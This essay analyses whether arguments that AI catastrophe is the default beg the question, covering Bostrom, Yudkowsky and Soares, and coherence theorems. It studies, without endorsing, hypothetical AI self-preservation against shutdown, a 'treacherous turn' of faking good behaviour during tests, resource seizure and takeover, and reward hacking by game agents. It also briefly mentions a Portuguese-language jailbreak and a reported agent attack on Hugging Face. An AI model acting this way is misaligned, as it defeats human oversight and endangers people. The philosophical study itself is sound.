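# Does calling AI catastrophe the default beg the question?

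## What is the charge, and when does an argument beg the question?

The default claim is that if people build superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI) without some special success in making it safe, we should expect an existential catastrophe. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The best-known academic statement of the claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

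Plenty of people think the default claim is simply false. Some critics make a different complaint, about the reasoning behind it. Defenders of the claim, they say, start from a picture of AI that already has the catastrophe in it and then announce that they have derived one. Philosophers call this begging the question: arguing from a premise that contains the conclusion, or from one that people who doubt the conclusion have received no reason to accept. (In casual English the phrase now often means "raising the question", which is not the sense at issue here.)

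### Bostrom's argument

Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom's answer is more guarded than the title suggests. He calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion (quoted in Agar's 2016 paper *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*). In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and soon far exceeds human ability. Bostrom bases his claim on three theses from earlier chapters and one everyday fact about people.

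- B1, first-mover advantage: the first superintelligence could get so far ahead of every rival that it could shape the future alone.
- B2, the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, that is, a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.
- B3, instrumental convergence: some means, such as survival, resources and power, are useful for a very wide range of final goals.
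- B4, human dependence: people consist of usable matter, and they live on resources that an AI could put to other uses.

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, illustrates orthogonality with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Instrumental convergence is the reason to think such an agent would not be harmless. It would count more reliably with more energy and computers, and it could not count if somebody switched it off. So it has reason to acquire those resources and to stop people from switching it off, though it values neither for its own sake. If it also has a decisive lead over all rivals, and people need the same energy and land, human extinction becomes a by-product of the counting.

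Bostrom hedges these steps. In his own summary the first superintelligence "may" be able to shape the future, "could easily" have goals foreign to ours and "would likely" have reason to gather resources without limit. The orthogonality thesis is only that great intelligence and terrible goals can occur together, and it implies nothing about how often they will. Bostrom needs a fifth premise to conclude that catastrophe is the *default*, and his replies to two obvious objections together supply it. The first objection is that developers would test the AI in a confined setting before releasing it. Bostrom answers that an AI with harmful goals would behave well during the tests in order to be released, and he calls its later change of conduct a treacherous turn. The second objection is that developers would give the AI benign goals. He answers with what he calls perverse instantiation, in which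 an AI satisfies the words of a goal in a way that the developers would hate. For example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles.

- B5, failure of ordinary precautions: neither testing nor an attempt to specify benign goals reliably keeps a superintelligence from having harmful ones.

The word "default" depends mostly on B5, which summaries of the argument tend to leave out. For instance, Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the takeover argument as three theses that separately support one conclusion. Two are orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The third, which replaces first-mover advantage, is the AI's ability to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control.

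Betz also words instrumental convergence much more strongly than Brundage does. In Brundage's version, several sub-goals would be useful to a wide variety of agents. In Betz's, all superintelligent systems, whatever their final goals, are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible. If the AI also has the power to take whatever it seeks, Betz's version leads almost directly to the conclusion that it displaces humanity, and a reader who doubts that conclusion will doubt the premise for much the same reasons. Brundage's version is easier to accept but proves less. Whether Bostrom's argument looks circular therefore depends partly on whose paraphrase one has read.

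### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

By 2025 the leading AI systems were large neural networks, and Yudkowsky and Soares built their case around how companies make them. Their conclusion is also stronger than Bostrom's: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In outline:

- Y1, growing: developers do not design the inner workings of a modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they do not understand what results.
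- Y2, wanting: training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it goal-directed, so that it behaves so as to bring about certain outcomes across many different circumstances.
- Y3, mismatch: the goals that come out of training are not the ones that the developers aimed at.
- Y4, displacement: very few of the goals that might come out are best served by a world with flourishing people in it.
- Y5, defeat: in a conflict with a superintelligence, humanity would lose.
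- Y6, one try: developers must succeed with the first AI that is able to kill everyone, because what they learned on weaker systems may not carry over and there is no second attempt.

Bostrom says that harmful goals are *possible* at any level of intelligence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict what training will produce. Their favourite comparison is with evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce and got creatures who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. If the comparison holds, Y3 plays the role that B2 and B5 together play in Bostrom's argument. Y4 still relies on instrumental convergence, since an AI with nearly any goal is supposed to have a use for the matter and energy that people need. Yudkowsky and Soares say less about speed, and Clara Collier pressed them on this in her 2025 review.

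### An early version of the charge

The complaint is older than either book. In October 2010 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carried an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then known. Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research there while it was helping to fund his project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The Scary Idea was that anyone who advances toward AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end of the human race.

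Goertzel wrote that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for this anywhere. So he assembled one himself out of four points that he had met in conversation and online:

- a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans;
- human values are complex and fragile, so that an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them;
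- once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" of rapid self-improvement is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it;
- a hard takeoff that does not begin from a provably friendly design is highly likely to end in an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He concluded that "The line of argument makes sense, if you accept the premises", but he did not accept them. He found the point about random minds reasonably plausible. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed a great deal over history and will go on changing. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes after a hard takeoff, and suspected that they depend on features of the AI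 that researchers would identify only by experimenting with early systems. He added that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

Goertzel alleged that the Institute's people relied on premises they had not argued for, though he never used the phrase "begging the question". His list already includes two of the three assumptions that later critics single out. One is a fast takeoff (his "hard takeoff"), a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that is too quick for people to learn and make corrections along the way. In the numbered arguments, it bears on B1 and Y6. The other is indifference, meaning that the AI gives human welfare no weight, or too little to affect what it does, without being hostile. This assumption belongs with B5, Y3 and Y4.

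His list omits one assumption, that a superintelligence would be an expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value according to one fixed ranking of outcomes. Critics argue that B3 and Y2 rely on this assumption because only an agent of roughly this kind would keep acquiring resources after it had enough.

### What the fallacy consists in

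The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry distinguishes two basic forms. In one, the premise and conclusion are the same proposition in different words, as when someone argues that free speech benefits the state because it is in the interest of the community that people speak freely. In the other, the arguer treats an open question as settled. For example, someone might argue that capital punishment is murder and therefore wrong. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but the argument assumes the disputed point, which is whether capital punishment is murder. This second form is the main concern in arguments about AI, where using words like "goal", "agent" and "intelligence" can also assume a disputed point.

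*Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) uses an example that recurs across the literature. A bank manager asks a loan applicant for a credit reference, and the applicant names a Mrs. Smith. The manager has never heard of her and asks how he can know that she is trustworthy. The applicant assures him that she is. Both the applicant and Mrs. Smith may be honest, but the manager began by doubting the applicant's word, and the reference depends entirely on that word. If the manager had phoned Mrs. Smith's own bank and received a good report, her reference would have given him some reason to trust the applicant.

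Defining question-begging precisely is an old difficulty. In a valid argument, the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false, so the conclusion is in some sense already contained in them. Šuster (2020), in *Begging the Question*, recounts John Stuart Mill's observation that whoever doubts the conclusion of a valid argument ought to doubt its premises as well. Every valid argument might therefore seem to beg the question.

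The usual answer is that a valid argument begs the question when a person could support its premise only by first establishing its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher John Biro: all members of the committee are old Etonians; Fortesque is a member; so Fortesque is an old Etonian. If the only way to establish the first premise is to ask each member where he went to school, then one must already know about Fortesque before asserting it, and the argument is useless to anyone wondering about him. But if a bylaw admits only old Etonians, one can learn the premise from the bylaw without having met Fortesque, and the same argument becomes informative.

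Bostrom's argument is not strictly valid, because it relies on "could" and "likely". Its premises, if true, would make catastrophe probable, but that alone doesn't show that it begs the question, since every good argument for a probable conclusion has premises like that. In a passage that Šuster quotes, the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan complained that many people cry "begging the question" as soon as they see that a premise would establish a conclusion they dislike. He thought this mistake was more common than the fallacy itself. Richard Robinson went further in 1971 and denied that the accusation was ever proper. In his view, one may object only that the conclusion does not follow or that one does not accept the premises. That seems too strong, because the bank manager has a different complaint, which is that the applicant has given him no help with the doubt he actually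 had. Still, much of what critics of the default claim call circular may be a disagreement about a premise.

Whether an argument helps also depends on who it is for. Davies (2008), in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, adopts Frank Jackson's distinction between working out what follows from things people already believe and convincing someone who doubts the conclusion. For Jackson (1984), an argument begs the question when it can't convince doubters because anyone who doubted the conclusion would have background beliefs that undermined the evidence for the premises. The distinction fits the AI debate well, although Vilaró, in *Una definición pragmática de la falacia de petición de principio*, rejects the suggestion that arguing has any purpose besides rational convincing. Readers who already expect explosive, goal-driven AI may learn from Bostrom what that expectation implies,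 while those who don't expect it can accept his inference and have no more reason to worry than before.

Whether an argument begs the question can also depend on which doubter it addresses. Sgaravatti, in *Petitio Principii*, makes circularity relative to a person's evidence, so the same argument can be circular for one reader and not for another. Sinnott-Armstrong (1999), in *Begging the question*, uses a similar idea. In Ritola's summary, seeing a hand in front of me is a reason to believe that it is a hand and not a foot, but it is no reason to believe that it is a real hand and not an illusion. Because a reason counts against particular alternatives, an economist who expects slow progress and a programmer who expects AI to absorb human values from human writing need different reasons. A defender of the default claim could answer either one and still beg the question against the other.

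Critics sometimes suggest that people came to believe in AI doom first and found the premises later. That would matter on what Ritola calls the subjective account of the fallacy, which looks at how an arguer's beliefs actually depend on one another. But it would tell us about the arguer and leave open whether the premises have support that a stranger could check, which is the question that matters for a published argument. Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of a lawyer who presents strong evidence that her client is innocent and then closes with "My client is innocent, because she is." Her closing line begs the question, but the evidence is as strong as it was before she said it. Similarly, a slogan about AI killing everyone may be circular without weakening the argument in the chapters behind it.

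### Three tests

All this yields three questions to put to any premise that critics of the default claim object to.

1. Restatement: is the conclusion, or something that differs from it only in wording, already stated in the premise?
2. Reasons: has someone who doubts the conclusion received a reason to accept the premise, one that does not itself rely on the conclusion?
3. Removal: does the argument survive without the premise?

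If a premise merely restates the conclusion, the argument is circular in the most obvious way. If the only reasons for a premise depend on the conclusion, the argument gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it. The removal test shows how much the conclusion depends on such a premise. For example, if we should still expect catastrophe without a fast takeoff, a defender who assumed one has argued badly, but the case is only slightly weaker without that assumption.

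Begging the question is easily confused with two other faults, leaving a premise undefended and relying on a false one. Leaving a premise undefended is often harmless. Bostrom does not labour the point that people need food and land (B4), because doubters of his conclusion already believe it. An undefended premise begs the question only when it is the point in dispute, so that the argument gives those who doubt the conclusion no reason to accept it. An argument can also pass every test above and still have a false premise. A critic can show that a premise is undefended by looking for support and finding none, but has to argue that a premise is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the logician Maurice Finocchiaro holds that a critic who says an argument depends on a false presupposition must produce a sound argument that the presupposition is false.

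Agar's objection to Bostrom illustrates the distinction, since it charges him with leaving a premise undefended. Agar grants that people could probably do little about a superintelligence that formed the goal of exterminating humanity, but he says Bostrom has not supported the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce one. Agar's wording doesn't quite fit Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom's AI needs no goal of extermination and kills people in the course of pursuing something else. To repair the objection, Agar could ask why one should expect goals whose pursuit has that effect, which would challenge B5.

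Defenders usually reply that each premise has a separate argument, and "separate" can mean two things. Premises are logically independent when neither entails the other. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are independent in this sense, since intelligence might place no limit on an agent's goals even if no means were useful for most of those goals. Premises are evidentially independent when the support for each would remain if the support for the other failed.

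The fourth point in Goertzel's reconstruction is that a hard takeoff without a provably friendly design very probably ends in an AI with no respect for people's right to exist. This is close to the Scary Idea itself, with a hard takeoff added. If the Institute's people had offered only this point and the claim that a hard takeoff is likely, their argument would have come very near to failing the restatement test. But the reconstruction also includes points about random minds and fragile values, which are reasons for the fourth point, and a person could accept either without having any view about extinction. They give a doubter something to weigh, so the argument is not circular. It does have a gap, because the claim that a *random* mind would be unfriendly matters only if building an AI resembles drawing a mind at random, and developers choose designs, train them and discard the ones they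 dislike. Someone has to argue that this selection makes too little difference.

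## Is the conclusion already contained in the definitions?

The strictest version of the charge is that defenders of the default claim define their terms so that catastrophe follows, whatever the evidence. Stipulating a meaning is fine in itself. If an engineer defines a "storm-proof" hull as one that no storm can sink, then storm-proof hulls survive storms by definition, but that doesn't show that any particular hull is storm-proof. She makes a mistake if she calls a hull storm-proof because it looks thick, then concludes that it will survive storms. She has used a definition to settle a question that needs a test. A reader can catch this mistake by replacing the word with its definition and checking what still has to be shown.

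### Predicting and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book in the American libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this "builds their conclusion into their premise". If "intelligence" includes steering, then any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world, and what should be a hypothesis about certain kinds of AI becomes a tautology about all of them. Understanding and acting are separate abilities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but can't drive the car or clear the traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, some means of acting, and persistent goals.

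In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares defend their definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of an engine. A rocket engine and an electric motor have little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that predicts and steers counts as intelligent, whatever its insides look like. They separate predicting from steering because only prediction has a right answer. Good predictors with the same information converge because they are checked against the same reality, while good steerers may pursue different goals, like two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. More computing power and data will tend to make an AI's predictions more accurate, but won't automatically make it steer where people want.

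They also allow that a system can do one kind of work, predicting or steering, in a narrow field. The stock market predicts short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers chessboards towards checkmate. But they deny that an AI could be superhumanly good at prediction in general without steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes means designing an experiment, then changing the plan halfway through because it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a sort of steering. The reviewer had read this reply and thought it showed only that systems that can't act will fail at certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but that doesn't mean it can control the weather.

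The rejoinder seems right. Running an experiment is a modest kind of steering, and it takes a further argument to get from there to steering a civilisation. But another of the reviewer's examples, markets, undercuts the accusation of tautology. The reviewer says that markets predict and steer, that nobody designed them or fully understands them, and that they have brought prosperity. If so, something can meet the definition of intelligence without bringing catastrophe, so catastrophe can't be part of the definition.

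The definition of "superintelligence" doesn't include extinction either. In the book, the word means a mind that far outdoes every human at nearly all kinds of predicting and steering. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office, describes a system that fits this definition and would probably not kill everyone. In the example, developers train an AI about as clever, cooperative and decent as the writer's friends, then run billions of copies at a hundred times human speed. Together, the copies would soon outdo humanity in science, business and war. They could guard against going bad by retiring each copy before long and having newer copies watch older ones. The writer concedes that developers would probably rush on to faster and more unified minds, which makes the example "kind of irrelevant in practice". One commenter expected the collective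 to go horribly wrong, citing how strange language models become when they talk to each other for a long time. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how AIs behave. If the definition included extinction, the commenter could have objected that the example contradicts itself.

With "superintelligence" replaced by its definition, the book claims that everyone dies if anyone uses something like present methods to build a system far better than any person at nearly all predicting and steering. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that the system would steer toward a fatal outcome (Y3 and Y4) and that people couldn't stop it (Y5). The definition also excludes an AI that answered every question brilliantly but never acted, so the book's claim wouldn't apply to it. Anyone who says that AI companies are heading for catastrophe therefore has to show that the companies are on course to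 build systems that steer.

The review is weakest where it says that language models "have no ability to act in the world" and that the parts of AI agents that set goals, plan and execute are traditional, hand-written software. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first point in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*. Early models such as GPT-2 learned only to match text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it does at a task. A model may predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still steer to a different punchline, because developers trained it not to swear.

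The agents of 2026 don't fit the reviewer's description either. Developers routinely let a language model use a computer, and the model writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries something else, sometimes for hours. The handwritten part is often little more than a loop that carries commands to the machine and results back to the model, while the trained network does most of the planning. The network still produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that concluding from this that "it only predicts" confuses levels, since at a comparable level human brains are predicting their next sensation.

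Companies built AI agents because agents are useful, and nothing in the meaning of "intelligence" guaranteed that they would. A commenter on *Using predictors in corrigible systems* grants that predictors are vastly safer than goal-directed systems, but expects pressure to turn them into agents anyway, because an agent can get things done without a person at every step. Someone can accept this reason to expect goal-directed AIs even if they think talk of doom is nonsense.

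### "Capable of taking over the world"

Collier's best-known objection to the book is that its argument needs a sudden jump in AI capability, but the debate after her review led to a narrower objection about wording. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote that the "It" in the book's title is "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world". (A misaligned AI has goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse.) He said that if developers build that by accident, it will take over the world. Collier replied that this is true by definition, since the description already includes the ability to take over the world. She doubted that *every* misaligned superintelligence would have that ability.

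Her doubts were about how the world works. Takeover stories tend to rely on biological engineering, and the biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that it would succeed without many rounds of slow experiments. She also called taking over the world a "two-place function", because whether an AI can do it depends on both the AI and how people respond, perhaps with AIs of their own. So there is no particular IQ at which world domination becomes possible. AIs might exceed human experts across a huge range of abilities and still be unable to overthrow humanity single-handedly.

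Harms's phrase has an innocent reading, though. He was arguing about how many attempts developers will get, so he had to pick out the AI with which a mistake would be fatal. People can discuss "the asteroid that is going to hit us" without supposing that every asteroid will. Another participant in the same discussion defined the AI that has to be right first time as whichever one would escape human control if developers had failed to align it, and distinguished it from superintelligence. Someone can accept that developers would get only one try with such an AI but deny that there will ever be one, perhaps because there will be enough checks and balances by the time anybody builds a superintelligence.

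On this reading, the phrase doesn't beg the question, but it also proves less. The book's title would mean that if anyone builds an AI that has the wrong goals and is able to take over the world, everyone dies. Even many sceptics could accept that. The title alarms people because they take "it" to mean any superintelligence. Defending that broader claim requires showing that a superintelligence built by present methods would be misaligned, and that thinking far better than people do would be enough to defeat them. Harms also remarks that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced misaligned AI with the techniques we are likely to have, "basically by the definition of 'sufficient'". This is true, but it leaves open how advanced an AI would have to be before nobody could control it.

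Some writers state this step explicitly. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists as a separate claim, with its own support, that badly motivated superhuman systems could take control of the future. The reviewer for the law and security site Lawfare counts this among the questions the book leaves open. A definition can also supply the step. *The Problem*, an essay by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. If "humans" there means humanity with all its armies, Collier's objection no longer applies. But then being superb at mathematics and programming is not enough to make an AI superintelligent, so someone who expects AI to reach that level needs a further reason to expect superintelligence.

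Collier found the same fault in the adjectives "deep" and "shallow". In the book's fictional takeover, an AI's "deep" capabilities defeat the company's "shallow" tricks for controlling it. One of the book's defenders quoted its evidence that such tricks fail. Companies had trained their models, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese helped them get past that kind of training. Collier replied that plenty of supervision techniques have worked fine. If you call the controls shallow and the capabilities deep, of course the controls will fail, but you have only decided how to use words. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has a similar worry about "power", which one can define so that it is trivially useful. Collier and the defender could have argued about how well safeguards carry over to new situations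 without using either adjective.

### One word in two senses

A separate objection, easily confused with the previous one, is that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument for AI risk to two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but in different senses of the word. The singularity claim concerns *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal. An agent with general intelligence could also think about whether its goal was a good one, as people do, and change it. So on their reading,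 the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

Logicians call this equivocation. A stock example is that feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark. Equivocation is nearly the opposite of begging the question, where the conclusion follows but the problem is in the premises. When an argument equivocates, a doubter may have excellent reasons to accept every premise, and the conclusion still doesn't follow. If Müller and Cannon are right, the premises don't contain the conclusion.

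Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they see no reason why the AI would not reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the revised goals, as humans sometimes do. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the AI would be dangerous. Programs already play Go better than any human and threaten nobody, because they process only the game. If a program could reason about the world beyond the board, defenders of the argument expect it to realise that it can't win if it is turned off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing all humans has negative utility.

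Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and he includes reflecting on goals. An AI that maximizes paperclips can ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better aim, but it would judge "better" by its current standard, the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its goal. An exception would be if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it and promised a great many paperclips in return for adopting a new goal. Similarly, the Go program can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. The statement is false if "utility" means games won. If it means pleasure minus suffering in the world, the program can agree that the statement is true and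 carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes being able to work out what one ought to do from wanting to do it. The orthogonality thesis allows that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on them.

This largely answers the charge of equivocation, because if "intelligence" means "ability to reach goals in a very wide range of circumstances" in both premises, they are about the same thing. We still don't know whether anyone will build a system with ability that wide, or whether its goals would stay the same as its ability grew.

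On the second, Häggström's defence does have, as he says, "a bit of circularity to it". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that other things matter more, and switch. Häggström answered that an AI that switched would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier project. If "goal" means that, no AI can outgrow its goal, whatever it does. He admits that his answer assumes that stable final goals of this sort are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would feel compelled to act on. He is sceptical of that, but he gives it some probability and lowers his estimate of the risk accordingly.

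Dung notes that this escape route may also depend on the meaning of a word. Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that nobody sincerely judges an act to be wrong without having some motivation to avoid it. This doesn't imply that a superintelligence that understood morality would behave well. If it said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strict internalist would conclude only that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement.

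Dung's better evidence comes from how developers train AI. With reinforcement learning, they can train a system to excel under almost any scoring rule, even a silly one. Some game-playing AIs have collected points by going round in circles indefinitely. How skilled these systems are places little limit on what they aim for. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for competence at a wide range of complex real-world tasks, which systems might learn only under certain scoring rules.

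Even a complete defence of orthogonality would leave a second ambiguity, in the word "can". Müller and Cannon's version of the argument concludes only that there is a *risk*, and a possibility is enough for that, but the claim that catastrophe is the default is about what to expect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that one of Stuart Armstrong's formulations reads more naturally as saying that all pairings of high intelligence and motivation are about equally likely, though he probably meant that very few are impossible. An argument that establishes the weaker statement and then relies on the stronger one equivocates, however "intelligence" is defined. Bostrom avoids this only because he also argues for B5, the claim that ordinary precautions fail.

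## Does the argument assume that a capable AI must be a goal-directed maximizer?

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether a highly intelligent AI would have a final goal at all. Even if future AIs have goals of a sort, they might not pursue them as relentlessly as the grass-counting agent does. For years the standard answer to both doubts came from decision theory. Coherence arguments aim to show that if an agent's choices don't fit expected-utility maximization, others can lead it into sure losses. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't accept sure losses, so it would be an expected-utility maximizer, and a maximizer with slightly wrong goals is what people fear. If this argument worked, B3 and Y2 would need little support beyond the premise that the AI is very capable.

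### The money pump

The simplest coherence argument concerns circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap a worse item for a better one. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader a dollar to swap A for C, because it prefers C to A. It will then pay another dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent now holds A again but is 3 dollars poorer. Its preferences give it no reason to stop, so the trader can repeat the cycle.

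The version in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses apples, pears and quinces. The agent loses by its own standards, because it wants all three fruits and could have spent the money on more of them.

Circular preferences violate only one of the conditions in the best-known theorem in this area, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists four:

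- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: its preference between two gambles doesn't change when somebody mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering.

If an agent meets all four conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. For example, an agent with utilities of 10 for an apple, 4 for a pear and 0 for nothing prefers an even chance of an apple or nothing (0.5 × 10 = 5) to a guaranteed pear (4).

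Yudkowsky applied this to AI by arguing that if people could spot an exploitable inconsistency in a superintelligence, the superintelligence could spot it too, and would remove it if that was worth the effort. He concluded that we should expect a superintelligence to look to us like an expected-utility maximizer.

### Every behaviour maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted that much in 2018 but denied that anything frightening follows. His example is a robot that only twitches, because its motors are wired to a random number generator. A utility function can assign 1 to the complete history of the world that actually happens, twitches included, and 0 to every other possible history. Any other movement would have produced a different history and scored 0, so the robot maximizes this function perfectly. The same construction works for a rock, or for an agent that always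 takes whichever option has the label "A".

A superintelligence that wanted to twitch as much as possible might well seize resources to protect itself from breaking down. Shah's robot wouldn't, because it has no desire to keep twitching. If it breaks down one day, the history with utility 1 is one in which it breaks down that day.

The construction also lets us count the victim of a money pump as coherent. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited her, because she wanted the trip. An agent that trades A for C, C for B, and B for A might likewise want that sequence of trades. If outcomes can be whole histories, no behaviour counts as incoherent, so we can't infer anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it is coherent.

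Shah also made the point by considering a world that an AI could predict with certainty. If the case for AI risk is sound, it should hold there too. That world would have no gambles, so most of the four conditions would not apply, and coherence would require only that an AI that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. It would be very odd if human extinction followed from that requirement.

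The obvious repair is to make utility depend only on the state of the world at some future time, not on how it got there. The twitching robot then no longer qualifies, and the theorem rules out some behavior. But the repair assumes that AIs will care about future states of the world, which is what the doubter wanted a reason to believe. One participant in a later discussion of Shah's essay made this point: if "coherent" means effective at bringing about future outcomes, one can derive goal-directedness from coherence, but in a way that is "partly trivial and circular". Of all the arguments in this dispute, the repaired coherence argument comes closest to begging the question in the strict sense.

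Yudkowsky addressed Shah's objection again in 2026 and said that it missed how the argument works. Developers train AIs by reinforcement learning in environments where the score depends on later outcomes. A strategy that goes in circles and wastes energy scores badly, so training would remove any preference for circular trades for their own sake. He thought this was also why OpenAI's agents had carried through their attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July.

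This is a plausible account of trained agents, and it doesn't presuppose catastrophe. But it now relies mainly on a claim about training, and only a little on the theorem. Shah had never objected to that kind of claim. He thought people probably would build goal-directed AIs, but he wanted anyone arguing this to explain why, without suggesting that mathematics had settled it. He has since become more confident that reinforcement learning on large neural networks could produce powerful AI, and so more inclined to expect that powerful AI will have goals.

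Ronny Fernandez tried to keep a closer link between maximization and goals. He agreed that any behaviour fits some utility function, but proposed that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. To predict the twitching robot, you could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole universe and picks the action with the best consequences according to Shah's contrived utilities would be much longer and predict no better. A chess program is easier to predict as a maximizer, because few people could work through its code by hand, while anyone who knows the game can ask what a player trying to win would do. Fernandez expected most systems more intelligent than we are to be goal-directed in this sense.

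Shah answered that this argument would also apply to laptops. Many of his relatives treat their laptops as if they were pursuing goals, because they have no better model, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. How we predict a thing partly reflects our own ignorance. The reply was that a mouse also counts as an agent under this definition but isn't dangerous, and that danger grows with the power of the optimizer one has to imagine to predict the thing's behavior. This answers the laptop objection but doesn't help with forecasting, because we would have to know how a future AI behaves before we could know that a maximizer is the best model of it.

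### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that Shah had shown only that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour. Coherence could still make some behaviours more likely than others. And even if an observer can invent preferences that would make a creature's behaviour coherent, the creature may not have those preferences.

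Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then accepts an upgrade with morning classes for 7 dollars, and then a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program might value that exact sequence of deals. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. The other couple is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we'd expect the second to drive off eventually.

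Grace guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent would usually end up close to where it began, with fewer conflicts. An agent that trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing one elaborate sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort, just as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three in succession with different plans. So becoming more coherent generally means pushing harder toward something. If Shah meant only that people could deliberately build a coherent agent without goals, Grace agrees with him.

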